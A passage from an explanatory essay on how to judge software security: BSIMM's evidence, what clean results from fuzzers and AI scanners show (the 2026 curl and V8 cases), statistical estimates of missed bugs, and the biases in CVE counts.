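BSIMM's creators have sometimes answered that they make no such claim. In an article on InformIT, a publisher's website, they contrast BSIMM with "faith-based" approaches and explain that it only tells firms what everyone else is doing, not what they should do. This is a fair defence of BSIMM as a survey, but it is little help to a buyer who wants to use a scorecard to judge whether a vendor's software is safe.

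At other times they have claimed more. In an interview (Sobel and McGraw, 2015), McGraw said that observing successful companies had taught the team, with some confidence, "what actually works in software security". *What Works in Software Security*, by McGraw, Chess and Migues, discusses 15 activities chosen because they were very common among 30 firms. Black Duck still makes both claims. Its blog post on the 2026 edition describes BSIMM as a record of what organizations do, and ends by presenting it as a guide to what is "proven to work".

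The argument for the bolder claim is that successful firms have already done the experimenting. Black Duck compares BSIMM to *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*, a self-help book based on the idea that others can copy the qualities successful people share. Weir and colleagues make the case more carefully. Their data cover 211 companies, many of them large and likely targets for attack. These companies have learned by trial and error, so the researchers reason that the activities most of them use are likely to be the most cost-effective.

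Trial and error works when people can see their errors. A firm can tell within a day whether faster computers help, but if it trains its programmers and then suffers no break-in, it can't tell whether the training helped, or whether anyone competent tried to break in. Weir and colleagues couldn't settle this from the records they analysed, which contain the activities and some facts about each company but no vulnerabilities or break-ins. The records also lack a comparison group of firms with poor security, which might do many of the same things.

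Weir and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their inference. Of the 43 development-team activities they studied, 12 appeared in more than half of the assessments since 2015. Six of those 12 detect vulnerabilities, four respond to known ones and only two prevent them. The researchers suggest that managers find prevention hardest to justify because nobody can quantify vulnerabilities that never occurred. Firms therefore adopt it later, even though, on the researchers' reading, academic work has shown it to be more cost-effective. If they are right, an activity's popularity partly reflects how easily managers can justify spending money on it.

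Regulation also makes activities common. In 2023, 88% of firms identified their privacy obligations and 79% coordinated the demands of different regulators, placing both activities among the ten most common. In the 2026 edition, nearly 30% more organizations were producing lists of the components in their software, which Black Duck attributes to government transparency requirements. SAFECode, an industry group that publishes its own guidance on secure development, cautions in *Interpreting the BSIMM* that the model in many ways leans toward compliance and day-to-day operations.

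Budgets also affect which practices firms use. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the number of firms building tests around ways to abuse their software fell by 25%, and the number keeping a list of the most likely attacks fell by 31%. Black Duck links these declines to smaller budgets and a preference for automation, and doesn't suggest that either activity had stopped working.

Firms also imitate one another. McGraw told Young that the best business cases he had seen for a security program showed a company's board that its peers were ahead. That may be a good way to get money for security, but it weakens the evidence in later surveys. If a firm adopts an activity because 80 others have, the count rises to 81 without any new evidence that the activity works.

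Rarity is also a poor guide to a practice's value. McGraw noted that only three or four of the 78 firms in the 2015 edition ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, and Young concluded that a firm might give them lower priority. Weir and colleagues found fuzzing tailored to a program's own interfaces in just 8% of assessments. Yet Mozilla relies on both. A bank that mostly runs its own internal software may have good reason to choose differently, but we can't learn that reason from a count of firms.

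The list of common activities is still useful. For a firm with no security program and no better evidence, copying what experienced firms do is a reasonable choice, and many of the activities help in obvious ways. Automated code review, for example, will catch some pasted database commands. But the counts don't show how much each activity helps. A firm needs to know that when it can afford only ten activities, and so does a buyer comparing two vendors with different lists.

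### The complaint from Dagstuhl

In June 2019 about 30 researchers and engineers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss how to measure the effects of secure development. Steve Lipner spoke about his experience with Microsoft's mandatory security process. Charles Weir and Laurie Williams, two of the four researchers behind the BSIMM analysis, also attended. Many of the participants had spent years developing or studying security practices, which gives their complaint more weight.

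In *Empirical Evaluation of Secure Development Processes*, Shostack, Smith and colleagues (2019) report "little empirical data to quantify the effects" of existing principles and methods. They write that without such data, companies find it extremely difficult to improve their processes rationally or to judge whether a technique is worth its cost. *A Security Practices Evaluation Framework*, a research project on measuring such practices, also calls the published evidence for their effectiveness limited. In a Shostack + Friends Blog post also titled *Empirical Evaluation of Secure Development Processes*, one of the organizers traces a related complaint to 1978, when two researchers objected that nobody had a method for deciding how much security a system needed.

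One working group at the seminar listed things that specialists believed but still wanted evidence for. The list included the importance of securing code from outside suppliers and of threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. Both are standard advice, and the group didn't suggest either was wrong.

The group also explained that evidence is hard to get because a company that records more defects after adopting a new practice may be creating more of them or just getting better at finding them. Someone who judged Mozilla's AI scanning only by the twentyfold jump in monthly security fixes would wrongly conclude that it had made Firefox less secure.

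For threat modelling, the group suggested several ways around the problem. Researchers could compare a team's list of threats with one prepared by experts for the same system, or watch teams at work. Companies could also keep their threat models and later check them against the vulnerabilities found. The models would probably be too sensitive to publish, but a company might be able to release the comparison.

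Someone could test BSIMM in a similar way, by matching each firm's scorecard with the vulnerabilities later reported in its products. The analysis would have to account for the greater attention that large, well-known firms attract from attackers and researchers. But outsiders can't get the scorecards. Weir and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see the data and couldn't share it, because even anonymized records might identify the companies.

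## What a clean test result shows

A buyer who can't see how a developer works may still get a test report that lists no vulnerabilities. McGraw would read that result as "who knows", while a supporter of testing would count it in the product's favor. In August 2026, two leading AI tools found no vulnerabilities in curl, one of the most heavily tested programs in the world. Within a day, another company was reporting new ones to its developers.

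### The empty list at curl

Curl is a free program and code library for moving data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and medical devices, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (2026) that it has roughly thirty billion installations. The project had fuzzed its code for years and constantly ran static analysis tools. AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

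On August 24 Stenberg posted that only three CVEs were waiting for the next curl release. He wrote that Anthropic's Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security "shows an empty list". AISLE then ran its own system on curl, and the next day Stenberg posted a new score, "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes both posts and reports that six of AISLE's reports became CVEs.

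Fort works for AISLE, which sells code audits, and the article ends by advertising one, but Stenberg's own pages support the main facts. Stenberg wrote in a weekly email, *Daniel's week* (2026), that in mid-August the project had three vulnerabilities in its queue and was receiving few reports. The release notes in Stenberg's *25 years on Apple computers* (2026) list ten new CVEs, the same total that Fort gives, and curl's record of one of the six credits Fort with finding it. Stenberg later wrote that AISLE had found more CVEs in curl than any other group or person, 35 in about a year. It is unclear why Fort counts the six among the 29 reports, since Fort dates three of them to August 26 and 27, after Stenberg had posted that number.

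Fort's summary of the result as "six to zero" is less fair. Mythos and Codex Security had scanned curl before, and the maintainers had been fixing what they found. If a developer keeps fixing everything a tool reports, the tool's list will shrink towards zero even if the program is full of bugs that the tool can't find. AISLE had also been scanning curl for about a year. The bug credited to Fort dates from version 7.71.0, released in 2020, so AISLE's earlier scans had presumably missed it too.

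More vulnerabilities followed. The next release, on October 14, fixed 22, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). curl's records show that several had been in the code for years:

- One could reveal a user's password for a website to a proxy, a server that relays the user's traffic. It dated from version 7.10.8, released in 2003.
- Another, which AISLE found, let a malicious server turn a download into an upload and receive data left over from an earlier transfer. It dated from version 7.15.0, released in 2005.
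- A third could leak the contents of memory next to the data being sent. It dated from version 7.86.0, released in 2022, and the record credits someone at Anthropic working with Claude.

All three bugs were present on August 24. The last is especially informative because Anthropic's own staff and models found it, and it was present when Mythos was finding no more bugs.

The most serious of the 22 was a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine, although Stenberg thought a crash much more likely. Curl had published only two other vulnerabilities of that severity since 2021. A researcher at Anthropic reported the bug on September 15, and the project brought its next release forward by two weeks because of it. That suggests users already had the faulty version, though Stenberg doesn't say when the mistake entered the code.

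The empty lists had some value. All six of AISLE's vulnerabilities were of low severity, and Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, observes that new findings tend to be less serious. It was reasonable to conclude in August that dangerous bugs in curl were rare and hard to find, but not that none were left. Even Stenberg expected more reports.

A clean result also depends on who decides what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently tightened their criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, and slightly stricter criteria could have excluded all five, producing another clean result.

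### The rule of three

Some clean results do support a number. Suppose a tester runs n trials, each with the same chance p of failing, and no trial affects another. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians often set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about one in a thousand. If the rate were higher, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time.

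The online shop's order form would score very well on this measure, even though it pastes input into a database command. If a million customers type in their order codes and nothing goes wrong, the failure rate is at most about three in a million. That estimate is fair for customers, but the rule assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker's inputs don't, and the text `x' OR '1'='1` works every time.

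Feeding the form random text instead of real order codes would be a better test, since a stray quotation mark might at least cause a visible database error. But many bugs appear only with a combination of inputs that random text will practically never produce. The table bug in Firefox, for example, needed an unusual height setting together with more than 65,535 rows.

If three in a million inputs cause a failure, even a program that sends random inputs, a thousand a second, would trigger one about every six minutes. The rule is useful for estimating how often ordinary use will set off a fault by accident. It can't bound the success of someone who chooses each input after seeing what the last one did. The same difficulty arises in tests that attack an AI model many times.

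### What a fuzzer hasn't reached yet

The rule of three uses only the number of trials that passed. A fuzzer can record much more, including the path each input took through the program. Marcel Böhme, the computer scientist whose account of seL4 appeared earlier, has worked on estimating residual risk from such records. Residual risk is the chance that a fuzzer would find a bug if it ran a little longer.

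The idea is to treat inputs as animals caught at random and paths as their species. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and seen 2,000 different paths, 50 of them exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use for unseen species, puts the chance that the next input takes a new path at

50 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 20,000

Of the million inputs, 50 took a path that no other input took, so each of those would have looked new if it had come last. The next input should therefore have about a 50-in-a-million chance of taking a new path. Böhme's *Adversarial Benchmarking* applies similar reasoning to the test sets that researchers use to compare tools. If a test set is a random sample of real problems, its contents almost entirely determine how common the missing kinds of problem are.

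An input that causes a new kind of crash also takes a new path, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no more than about 1 in 20,000. For a fuzzer that generates inputs at random, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of three in a million. The Good-Turing estimate is more helpful for deciding when to stop. If many paths have been taken only once, the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program, and it is too early to conclude much from the lack of crashes. If nearly every path has been taken hundreds of times, running the same fuzzer for another week will probably add little.

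When an input reaches new code, most modern fuzzers save it and try variations on it, so a bug that was very hard to reach on the first day may be easy to reach on the tenth. The simple estimate can therefore understate the remaining risk, because it treats the whole run as one random sample.

A clean result also covers only what this fuzzer, as configured, can reach. A fuzzer needs a target, a short piece of code that passes its inputs to some part of the program. If no target calls a function, even billions of inputs will leave it untested. Google (2024) used AI to write and improve fuzz targets for open-source projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption, and had probably been there for two decades. Fuzzing with the existing targets couldn't have found it, so a long run without crashes on them would not have been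 evidence that it was absent.

Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* tests whether a larger search finds more vulnerabilities. The team collected 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source Java projects and ran Jazzer, a leading fuzzer for Java, on each project. With 3 processor cores and 12 hours per target, Jazzer exploited 8 of the 54. With 50 cores and 24 hours, it reached three more dangerous operations in the code but still exploited only 8 vulnerabilities. The team wanted to show the value of adding AI agents to the fuzzer and chose the test set itself, so another set might give a better rate. Still, someone who saw that the larger run exploited no more vulnerabilities than the smaller one might have wrongly concluded that Jazzer had found everything, when it had missed 46.

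### Estimating the bugs that two methods missed

A single method can't show what it misses, so it helps to compare it with a different one. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

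The same reasoning applies to bugs. Suppose one method finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m bugs are on both lists. If the methods work independently, the first should have found the same share of the second's bugs as of all N bugs in the program:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

A large overlap suggests that few bugs remain, and a small one suggests that there are many more. This method is called capture-recapture.

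In October, Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, published figures comparing two tools that look for bugs in newly added code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript (Groß, 2026, *Fuzzers vs. AI*). Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines and usually begins testing a change within a few hours. BigSleep is an AI system that reviews changes once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

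Even counting the bugs each tool had found took some work. Between April and September, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316. Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 to BigSleep's 95, but many of these were duplicates or described intended behaviour. After Groß kept only the vulnerabilities that had led to a fix and weren't marked as duplicates, BigSleep had 45 and Fuzzilli 37.

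Groß reports a 25% overlap between the two tools. Because this method tends to underestimate overlap, Project Zero also ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of roughly 60%. The table shows the results of the capture-recapture formula for both figures, read in the natural way as shares of all distinct bugs that either tool found. It also includes a row for 25% read as a share of Fuzzilli's list alone.

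| Overlap | Found by both (m) | Estimated total (N) | Estimated to be missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all bugs found | 16.4 | 102 | 36 |
| 60% of all bugs found | 30.8 | 54 | 3 |
| 25% of Fuzzilli's bugs | 9.3 | 180 | 107 |

The 60% row is a rough illustration because it combines an overlap from one set of bugs with counts from another. With about 16 bugs in common, random variation alone would give the first estimate a margin of about 28 in either direction.

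The method's assumptions are a bigger problem than chance. One assumption is that a bug found by one tool remains for the other to find. In V8, engineers may fix a bug that Fuzzilli reports before BigSleep's next daily run, so the bug counts as found only by Fuzzilli even though BigSleep might have caught it. This makes m too small and the estimated total too large. Failing to recognize that two reports describe the same bug has the same effect. Groß describes one case in which Google's system apparently missed a duplicate because the two crashes looked slightly different. Both problems suggest that 102 is too high.

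Differences in how hard bugs are to find push the estimate the other way. A program might have 100 bugs, 50 of them easy to find and 50 hard. Each tool has an 80% chance of finding any given easy bug and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each tool finds 42.5 bugs, about 32 of which the other tool also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 56. Together the tools find about 53, so only about three bugs seem to remain, when the real number is about 47.

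That invented program has an overlap of 61%, and its estimates nearly match the 60% row in the table. So we would expect the encouraging figure of three missed bugs in V8 whether the tools had found almost everything or had found the same easy half and missed most of the rest.

Tools that specialize in different kinds of bugs cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If a fuzzer found every memory bug and an AI system found every logic bug, no bugs would be left, but m would be zero and the formula would give an infinite total. V8 also kept changing during those six months, so N includes bugs that existed for only part of that time and doesn't estimate how many V8 contained on any particular day.

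These figures are too uncertain for Google to estimate how many bugs remain in V8, but they do show the danger of relying on one tool. If the lower overlap estimate is right, BigSleep missed about 21 of the 37 vulnerabilities that Fuzzilli found. If the higher one is right, BigSleep still missed about six, and Fuzzilli missed about 14 of BigSleep's 45. Groß recommends that software makers use both.

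### Adding people and other tools

The V8 comparison covers two automated tools and one unusual program. Elder and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on the OpenMRS medical records system. One group of testers worked through test cases they had written from a public web security standard, while others followed their hunches. Two automated tools attacked the running system without access to its source code, and three static analysis tools searched the code.

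Each approach caught vulnerabilities that the others missed, so repeating just one could have been misleading. If a hospital had paid for only one test, fixed everything on the list, and run the same test again, it could have received a clean report while its records system still had the vulnerabilities that the other approaches caught.

Both kinds of manual testing found at least as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated tools. AI systems like BigSleep have probably changed that since 2022, but the finding still matters when reading an older clean report from an automated scanner. Elder and colleagues advise organizations that want to find "all" the vulnerabilities in a system to use as many techniques as their resources allow.

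Extra methods help less when they miss the same kinds of bugs. Park and Yun (2026) write in *Agentic Fuzzing* that fuzzers and static analysis tools struggle with logic bugs in mature programs. Such a bug may take several steps of reasoning to trigger, and nothing distinctive happens when it is triggered. In the shop with consecutive order numbers, a customer who changes one digit sees someone else's address on a page that loads normally. A fuzzer and a static analysis tool could find the same ten bugs in that shop and both miss this one. Capture-recapture would then estimate the total at ten, with none left to find.

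### Making a clean result informative

An empty list of findings would be much more informative if it came with details of which version the tool examined, which parts of the code it read, how long it ran, and whether it had scanned the program before. A first scan that finds nothing is a better sign than a clean tenth scan after nine rounds of fixes, because the earlier rounds have removed the bugs that the tool is good at finding.

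Testers often summarize their effort as coverage, the share of the code that their tests ran. Böhme and colleagues at Google found that the fuzzer with the best coverage may be the worst at finding bugs, so high coverage doesn't prove that a test was thorough. But bugs are so rare that counting them gives erratic results, and in the group's later work, coverage on one set of programs was often a better predictor than bug counts of which fuzzers would find the most bugs on another set. Low coverage is easier to interpret, because a test can't trigger a bug in code it never runs.

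A second, independent method is more useful if the testers plan the comparison in advance. Both teams should examine the same frozen version without seeing each other's results. The developer should hold back fixes until both have finished, so that bugs found by one team aren't fixed before the other can find them. A hospital could do this with a trial copy of a records system. A browser maker could run both tools on an old version, since it couldn't reasonably leave known vulnerabilities open for weeks to get better statistics.

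The most direct way to find out what a test would miss is to plant bugs and count how many it catches. Suppose a developer hides 20 vulnerabilities in a private copy of the program and the testers find 15. Their detection rate is about 75%. If they find no real vulnerabilities in the same search, we can work out how surprising that would be if some were there. With a detection rate d, and treating each find as independent, the chance of missing all of k real vulnerabilities is

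(1 − d)ᵏ

At a 75% detection rate, a test would miss a single vulnerability one time in four, but if there were three, it would miss all of them less than 2% of the time. Jazzer's detection rate on Team Atlanta's test set was 8 in 54, or about 15%. At that rate, a program with ten vulnerabilities would still get a clean result about one time in five. Two reports of "no vulnerabilities found" can therefore differ greatly in value, and a reader can't tell them apart without the detection rate.

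The planted bugs have to resemble the real ones. If a developer plants twenty pasted database commands, a good score shows only that the testers can find pasted database commands. Team Atlanta planted 15 of its 54 vulnerabilities, basing them on patterns from real software, and took the others from real CVEs and a competition for AI security systems. An AI model may have read about published bugs in training and recognize them without searching, which is partly why Team Atlanta is limiting access to its test set.

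Developers can also test their tools on bugs that nobody has published yet. When AISLE's reports arrived, curl's maintainers could have rerun the other tools on the August version, with more time or different instructions, and counted how many of the six bugs those tools found, though six is a tiny sample. Even testers who find all 20 of 20 planted bugs could still be missing up to about 15% of similar bugs, by the rule of three.

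## Whether vulnerability counts measure security

Planting bugs requires a private copy of the program and usually the developer's help, so most buyers and researchers instead look up how many vulnerabilities people have already reported in a product. Journalists use these counts too. According to the security company Tripwire, headlines based on CVE counts named Internet Explorer the most vulnerable product in 2014, Apple's OS X in 2015 and Android in 2016. Supporters of practice-based assessment also need a figure like this to test their practices against.

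### What goes into a count

A product's number of entries in the catalogue is roughly the result of multiplying four things:

entries = vulnerabilities present × share found × share published × entries per published vulnerability

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two records systems. Many hospitals use System A, and its maker pays outsiders who find bugs, so many people look for them. Hardly anyone looks for bugs in System B.

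| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities present | 100 | 300 |
| Share found in a year | 60% | 10% |
| Share published | 100% | 50% |
| Entries per published vulnerability | 1 | 1/5 |
| Entries in the catalogue | 60 | 3 |
| Vulnerabilities left after fixes | 40 | 270 |

The difference in searching alone is enough to mislead the hospital. If both makers published everything and gave each vulnerability its own entry, A would have 60 entries and B would have 30, although B has nearly seven times as many vulnerabilities left. B's maker lowers its count further by fixing half of the reported bugs without publishing them and grouping the rest five to an entry.

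Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, described these distortions from the inside. Steve Christey edited the CVE catalogue and Brian Martin helped to maintain a rival database, and they were tired of seeing people misuse their data to rank competing products. They named four kinds of bias:

- **Selection bias** comes from what researchers choose to examine and which sources a database monitors. In August 2008 one researcher with a simple method for finding symlink vulnerabilities, which involve files that point to other files, caused a spike in that category on his own.
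- **Publication bias** comes from what people choose to disclose. A prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems began keeping them private to give his new business an advantage. Christey and Martin expected articles about the changing totals that wouldn't mention this.
- **Abstraction bias**, a term they coined, comes from how a database divides faults into entries. One database may give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier, and another may give them ten.
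- **Measurement bias** comes from errors in analysing a vulnerability, such as overestimating its severity.

Christey and Martin thought accurate statistics were very difficult to produce but not impossible. In their conference presentation, also called *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), they gave only "good-ish" examples because they had seen no truly good ones.

### How the catalogue counts

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, tell the organizations that create CVE entries to consider whether developers could fix two faults independently. Suppose a program pastes a customer's text into a database command on three separate pages. Each page needs its own fix, so the program should get three entries. If all three pages call one shared function that contains the faulty command, one fix repairs them all and the program gets one entry.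 Before any fix, an attacker can use any of the three pages in either case.

Before this test, the number of entries depended on the type of vulnerability, so the three pages might have shared a single entry. The CVE Project (2016) proposed the change. The program doesn't apply new rules to old entries, so a chart covering twenty years combines entries counted under different rules.

The rules leave a lot to judgment. Many of the organizations that create entries are software makers, and a maker normally gets the first chance to decide about vulnerabilities in its own product. It should create an entry when it can't tell whether something is a vulnerability, and only one entry when it can't tell whether two faults are separate. It must not create entries for vulnerabilities that nobody intends to make public, so a company that fixes the vulnerabilities it finds without disclosing them keeps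 its count low. The rules recommend, but don't require, disclosing anything that could cause significant harm or that customers need to act on.

Firefox 150, the April release with the AI-found bugs, shows how much a vulnerability count can depend on the vendor's reporting policy. Mozilla (2026) listed 43 entries in its advisory for that version. Forty describe single bugs, and the other three group 154, 55 and 107 bugs that Mozilla found internally. With one entry per bug, the advisory would have had 356 entries. Mozilla adds that some browser makers create no entries for bugs they find themselves, and under that policy the advisory would have had at most 38. Firefox's count was therefore bound to jump in October, when Mozilla began giving each bug its own entry.

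The range was even wider for Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory. According to *BHUSA15* (2015), a blogger's notes from a security conference, the firm Secunia had counted it as 210 vulnerabilities, the speakers counted one, and some of the audience counted three. More than 100 vendors had products with the bug, so a high count may help someone tracking what needs a patch. The current CVE rules call for a single entry when products share the faulty code.

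### What the surge of 2026 measured

The catalogue gained 48,150 entries in 2025 and about 100,000 by mid-November 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The second figure varies by source. The security company VulnCheck had 100,222 on November 13, while the website CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

The jump surprised specialists. In mid-2026, forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected roughly 66,000 entries for the year. That was already 46% above their original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

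An entry's date shows when someone reported a fault, which may be long after a programmer made it, so the 20-year-old bug in Firefox counts towards 2026. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching with AI. Anthropic's program for finding vulnerabilities accounts for only 442 entries, so most of the searching must have happened elsewhere. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains many widely used open-source programs, takes part in Anthropic's program, and VulnCheck reports that Apache's published CVEs rose by more than 170%. As with Firefox, the rise probably reflects the extra searching more than worse code.

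Record-keeping also contributed to the rise in CVEs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains that GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their cataloguing and added old records. There is also more software than before.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quoted a comment that called the pace of discovery insane, and he agreed that it is "a new world". One of his readers replied that this was good news, because the bugs were probably there already and developers were now fixing them. The reader is probably right about most of them, although a fix protects only the customers who install it. Some of the bugs must be new, and the yearly total doesn't show how many. Records like curl's, which give the version that introduced each bug, would let researchers separate old bugs from recent ones.

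### Judging the response

Chisnall argues in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Application Security Policies* that if people find 10 vulnerabilities in one program and 20 in another, we learn nothing about how many remain in either. He thinks the important question is what happens when someone finds a vulnerability.

The first claim is slightly too strong. If the same people searched both programs equally well, the one with 20 known vulnerabilities probably has about twice as many left to find as the other. But a buyer looking at public counts rarely knows how hard anyone searched, and Chisnall is right in that case.

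The obvious measure of a vendor's response is time to repair, which can be compared with how quickly attackers act. In VulnCheck's figures, which Cornelißen reports, the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A vendor that took 90 days to fix each published vulnerability would have finished before the first exploitation more than half the time in 2025 and less than half the time in 2026, assuming its vulnerabilities were typical of those that attackers go on to use. Attacks come much sooner when someone has published a working demonstration. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks with such a demonstration began within 48 hours of its release. CISA now gives US federal agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous cases.

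Average repair times can make a slow developer look fast, because they usually include only finished repairs. If a company fixes nine bugs in ten days each and ignores a tenth for years, its average stays at ten days until it fixes the tenth. One of the bugs fixed in Chrome's August release had gone unfixed since September 2021.

Measured fix times also depend on the starting point. Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public from the start, and more than 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity. Measuring from publication to fix will therefore make curl look slower than before, even if its maintainers work at the same speed.

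Fast repairs also aren't always good ones. A developer who responds to SQL injection by filtering a few suspicious characters may finish in an hour, while one who rewrites every database command may need a week. Time to repair is measured only from when the developer or the public learns of a vulnerability, so it excludes any period when only attackers knew about it.

### Density and severity

Vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code, corrects for program size. A program with 40 known vulnerabilities in four million lines has a density of 10, and one with 20 in one million lines has a density of 20. Density is a fair way to compare how carefully people wrote the code. A hospital choosing between the two might still prefer the smaller program, since it has half as many known vulnerabilities for attackers to try. Any problem with the vulnerability count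 also affects the density, and a developer can lower the density by adding harmless code.

Severity-weighted counts are meant to give dangerous bugs more influence. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Adding up the scores treats four bugs rated 2.5 as equal to one rated 10, which is hard to defend if the four cause only safe crashes and the one exposes patient records. Christey and Martin also noticed that analysts often assume the worst when a report is vague, so a bug can get a higher score if it is reported carelessly.

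Weighting by severity doesn't fix the grouping problem either. In the Firefox 150 advisory, 13 of the 43 entries are rated high, but three entries contain all 180 of the AI-found bugs that Mozilla rated high. Missing scores are also a growing problem. Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* warns that most new CVEs will arrive without a severity assessment from NIST, on which many organizations rely. Tenable benefits from this worry because it sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, but organizations do need scores to weight a count.

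### Vulnerabilities that attackers use

Counting only the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited comes closer to measuring harm. VulnCheck puts these at about 1.4% of entries. But the organizations that track exploitation disagree widely about the number. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, combines several catalogues, while Google's threat researchers keep their own count (Greig 2026, *Google*).

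| Who counts | What they count | Period in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | To mid-November | 1,363 |
| Zero Day Clock | Vulnerabilities that any of several catalogues newly listed | First eight months | 674 |
| Google | Vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the period | First eight months | 141 |

Part of the difference arises because Zero Day Clock uses the date when a catalogue first listed a vulnerability, which can be years after its disclosure. Google's total includes only vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited within the eight months.

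A narrower count covers only the zero-days that attackers used. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). These figures are much steadier than the CVE totals, but Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that they may not include every case. A zero-day used with great care to spy on a few people may never be counted.

Around midyear, the FIRST forecasters thought the number of urgent vulnerabilities was staying flat while the total surged. Later figures make that doubtful. Google counted 141 cases in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two thirds higher. In VulnCheck's data, the share of vulnerabilities exploited stayed steady while the total doubled, which also implies that many more were exploited. Zero Day Clock's makers refuse to divide the exploited count by the total, because more organizations can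 now create CVE entries, which inflates only the total. Their caution is sensible, but the growth in CVE entries doesn't explain why the exploited count rose.

Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers' rapid use of particular high-risk vulnerabilities, and think AI may be helping attackers work backwards from published patches to the flaws they fix. A higher count of exploited vulnerabilities may therefore reflect faster attackers and customers who are slow to install patches, as well as worse software.

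The count for a single product is also usually too small to support a ranking. A records system with no exploited vulnerabilities may be very secure, or it may run in so few hospitals that no criminal has tried to attack it.

### Exploit prices and insurance losses

Governments and criminals pay for working exploits. In principle, the price reflects how hard it is for a skilled attacker to break the product today, including through bugs nobody has reported, which no public count can measure. If the price of an exploit for a browser doubles while demand stays the same, the browser has probably become harder to attack.

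Exploit prices depend partly on demand, which is rarely the same for different products. An exploit for a popular phone is valuable partly because many of the people buyers want to target carry one. An exploit for an obscure records system might sell for very little even if it took months to develop. Buyers and sellers also have good reasons to keep their deals secret, and a broker's advertised price may differ from what anyone pays.

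Insurance losses measure harm in money, which is useful to companies deciding how much to spend on security, but payouts also depend on the victim's backups, the terms of the policy and how quickly staff noticed the attack. Many break-ins begin with a stolen password and involve no software vulnerability. An insurer could compare losses at similar hospitals that use different records systems, but it would need many claims and a reliable record of how each attacker got in. Without that record, insurance losses are better evidence about customers than about their software.

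### Comparisons that hold up

The ratio of two products' vulnerability counts estimates the ratio of vulnerabilities present if both products have the same share of vulnerabilities found, the same share published and the same rule for entries, because those terms in the formula then cancel. The hospital could hire one team to spend the same number of weeks on trial copies of both systems and count the results by one rule. The team may still find a larger share of the vulnerabilities in one system because it knows that system's programming language better. Planting similar bugs in both copies would test for this.

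A difference in counts can also arise by chance. Suppose the team finds 20 vulnerabilities in the first system and 10 in the second. If each find were equally likely to come from either system, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in ten, so the hospital has only a weak reason to prefer the second system.

A developer can make a similar comparison over time by running today's tools on this year's version and on versions from earlier years. Unlike yearly CVE totals, this keeps the search constant. The tools should be ones the developer hasn't already used to clean up the code. Within one project, vulnerability density can be informative if people have searched all the code about equally well. Google has used it to compare programming languages in Android.

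Unequal searching is less of a problem when the system that fewer people examine has more published vulnerabilities. That system probably does contain more, unless its maker is more willing to publish them or splits the same flaws into more entries.

Anyone planning such a comparison needs to know how well the tools detect bugs, but licences can make this hard to find out. Black and Fong report that many agreements for security testing tools forbid customers to publish evaluations or comparisons with rival products. Participants in their workshop thought this slowed the development of better techniques. Buyers could ask for contracts that explicitly allow publication.

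## What studies of security practices have found

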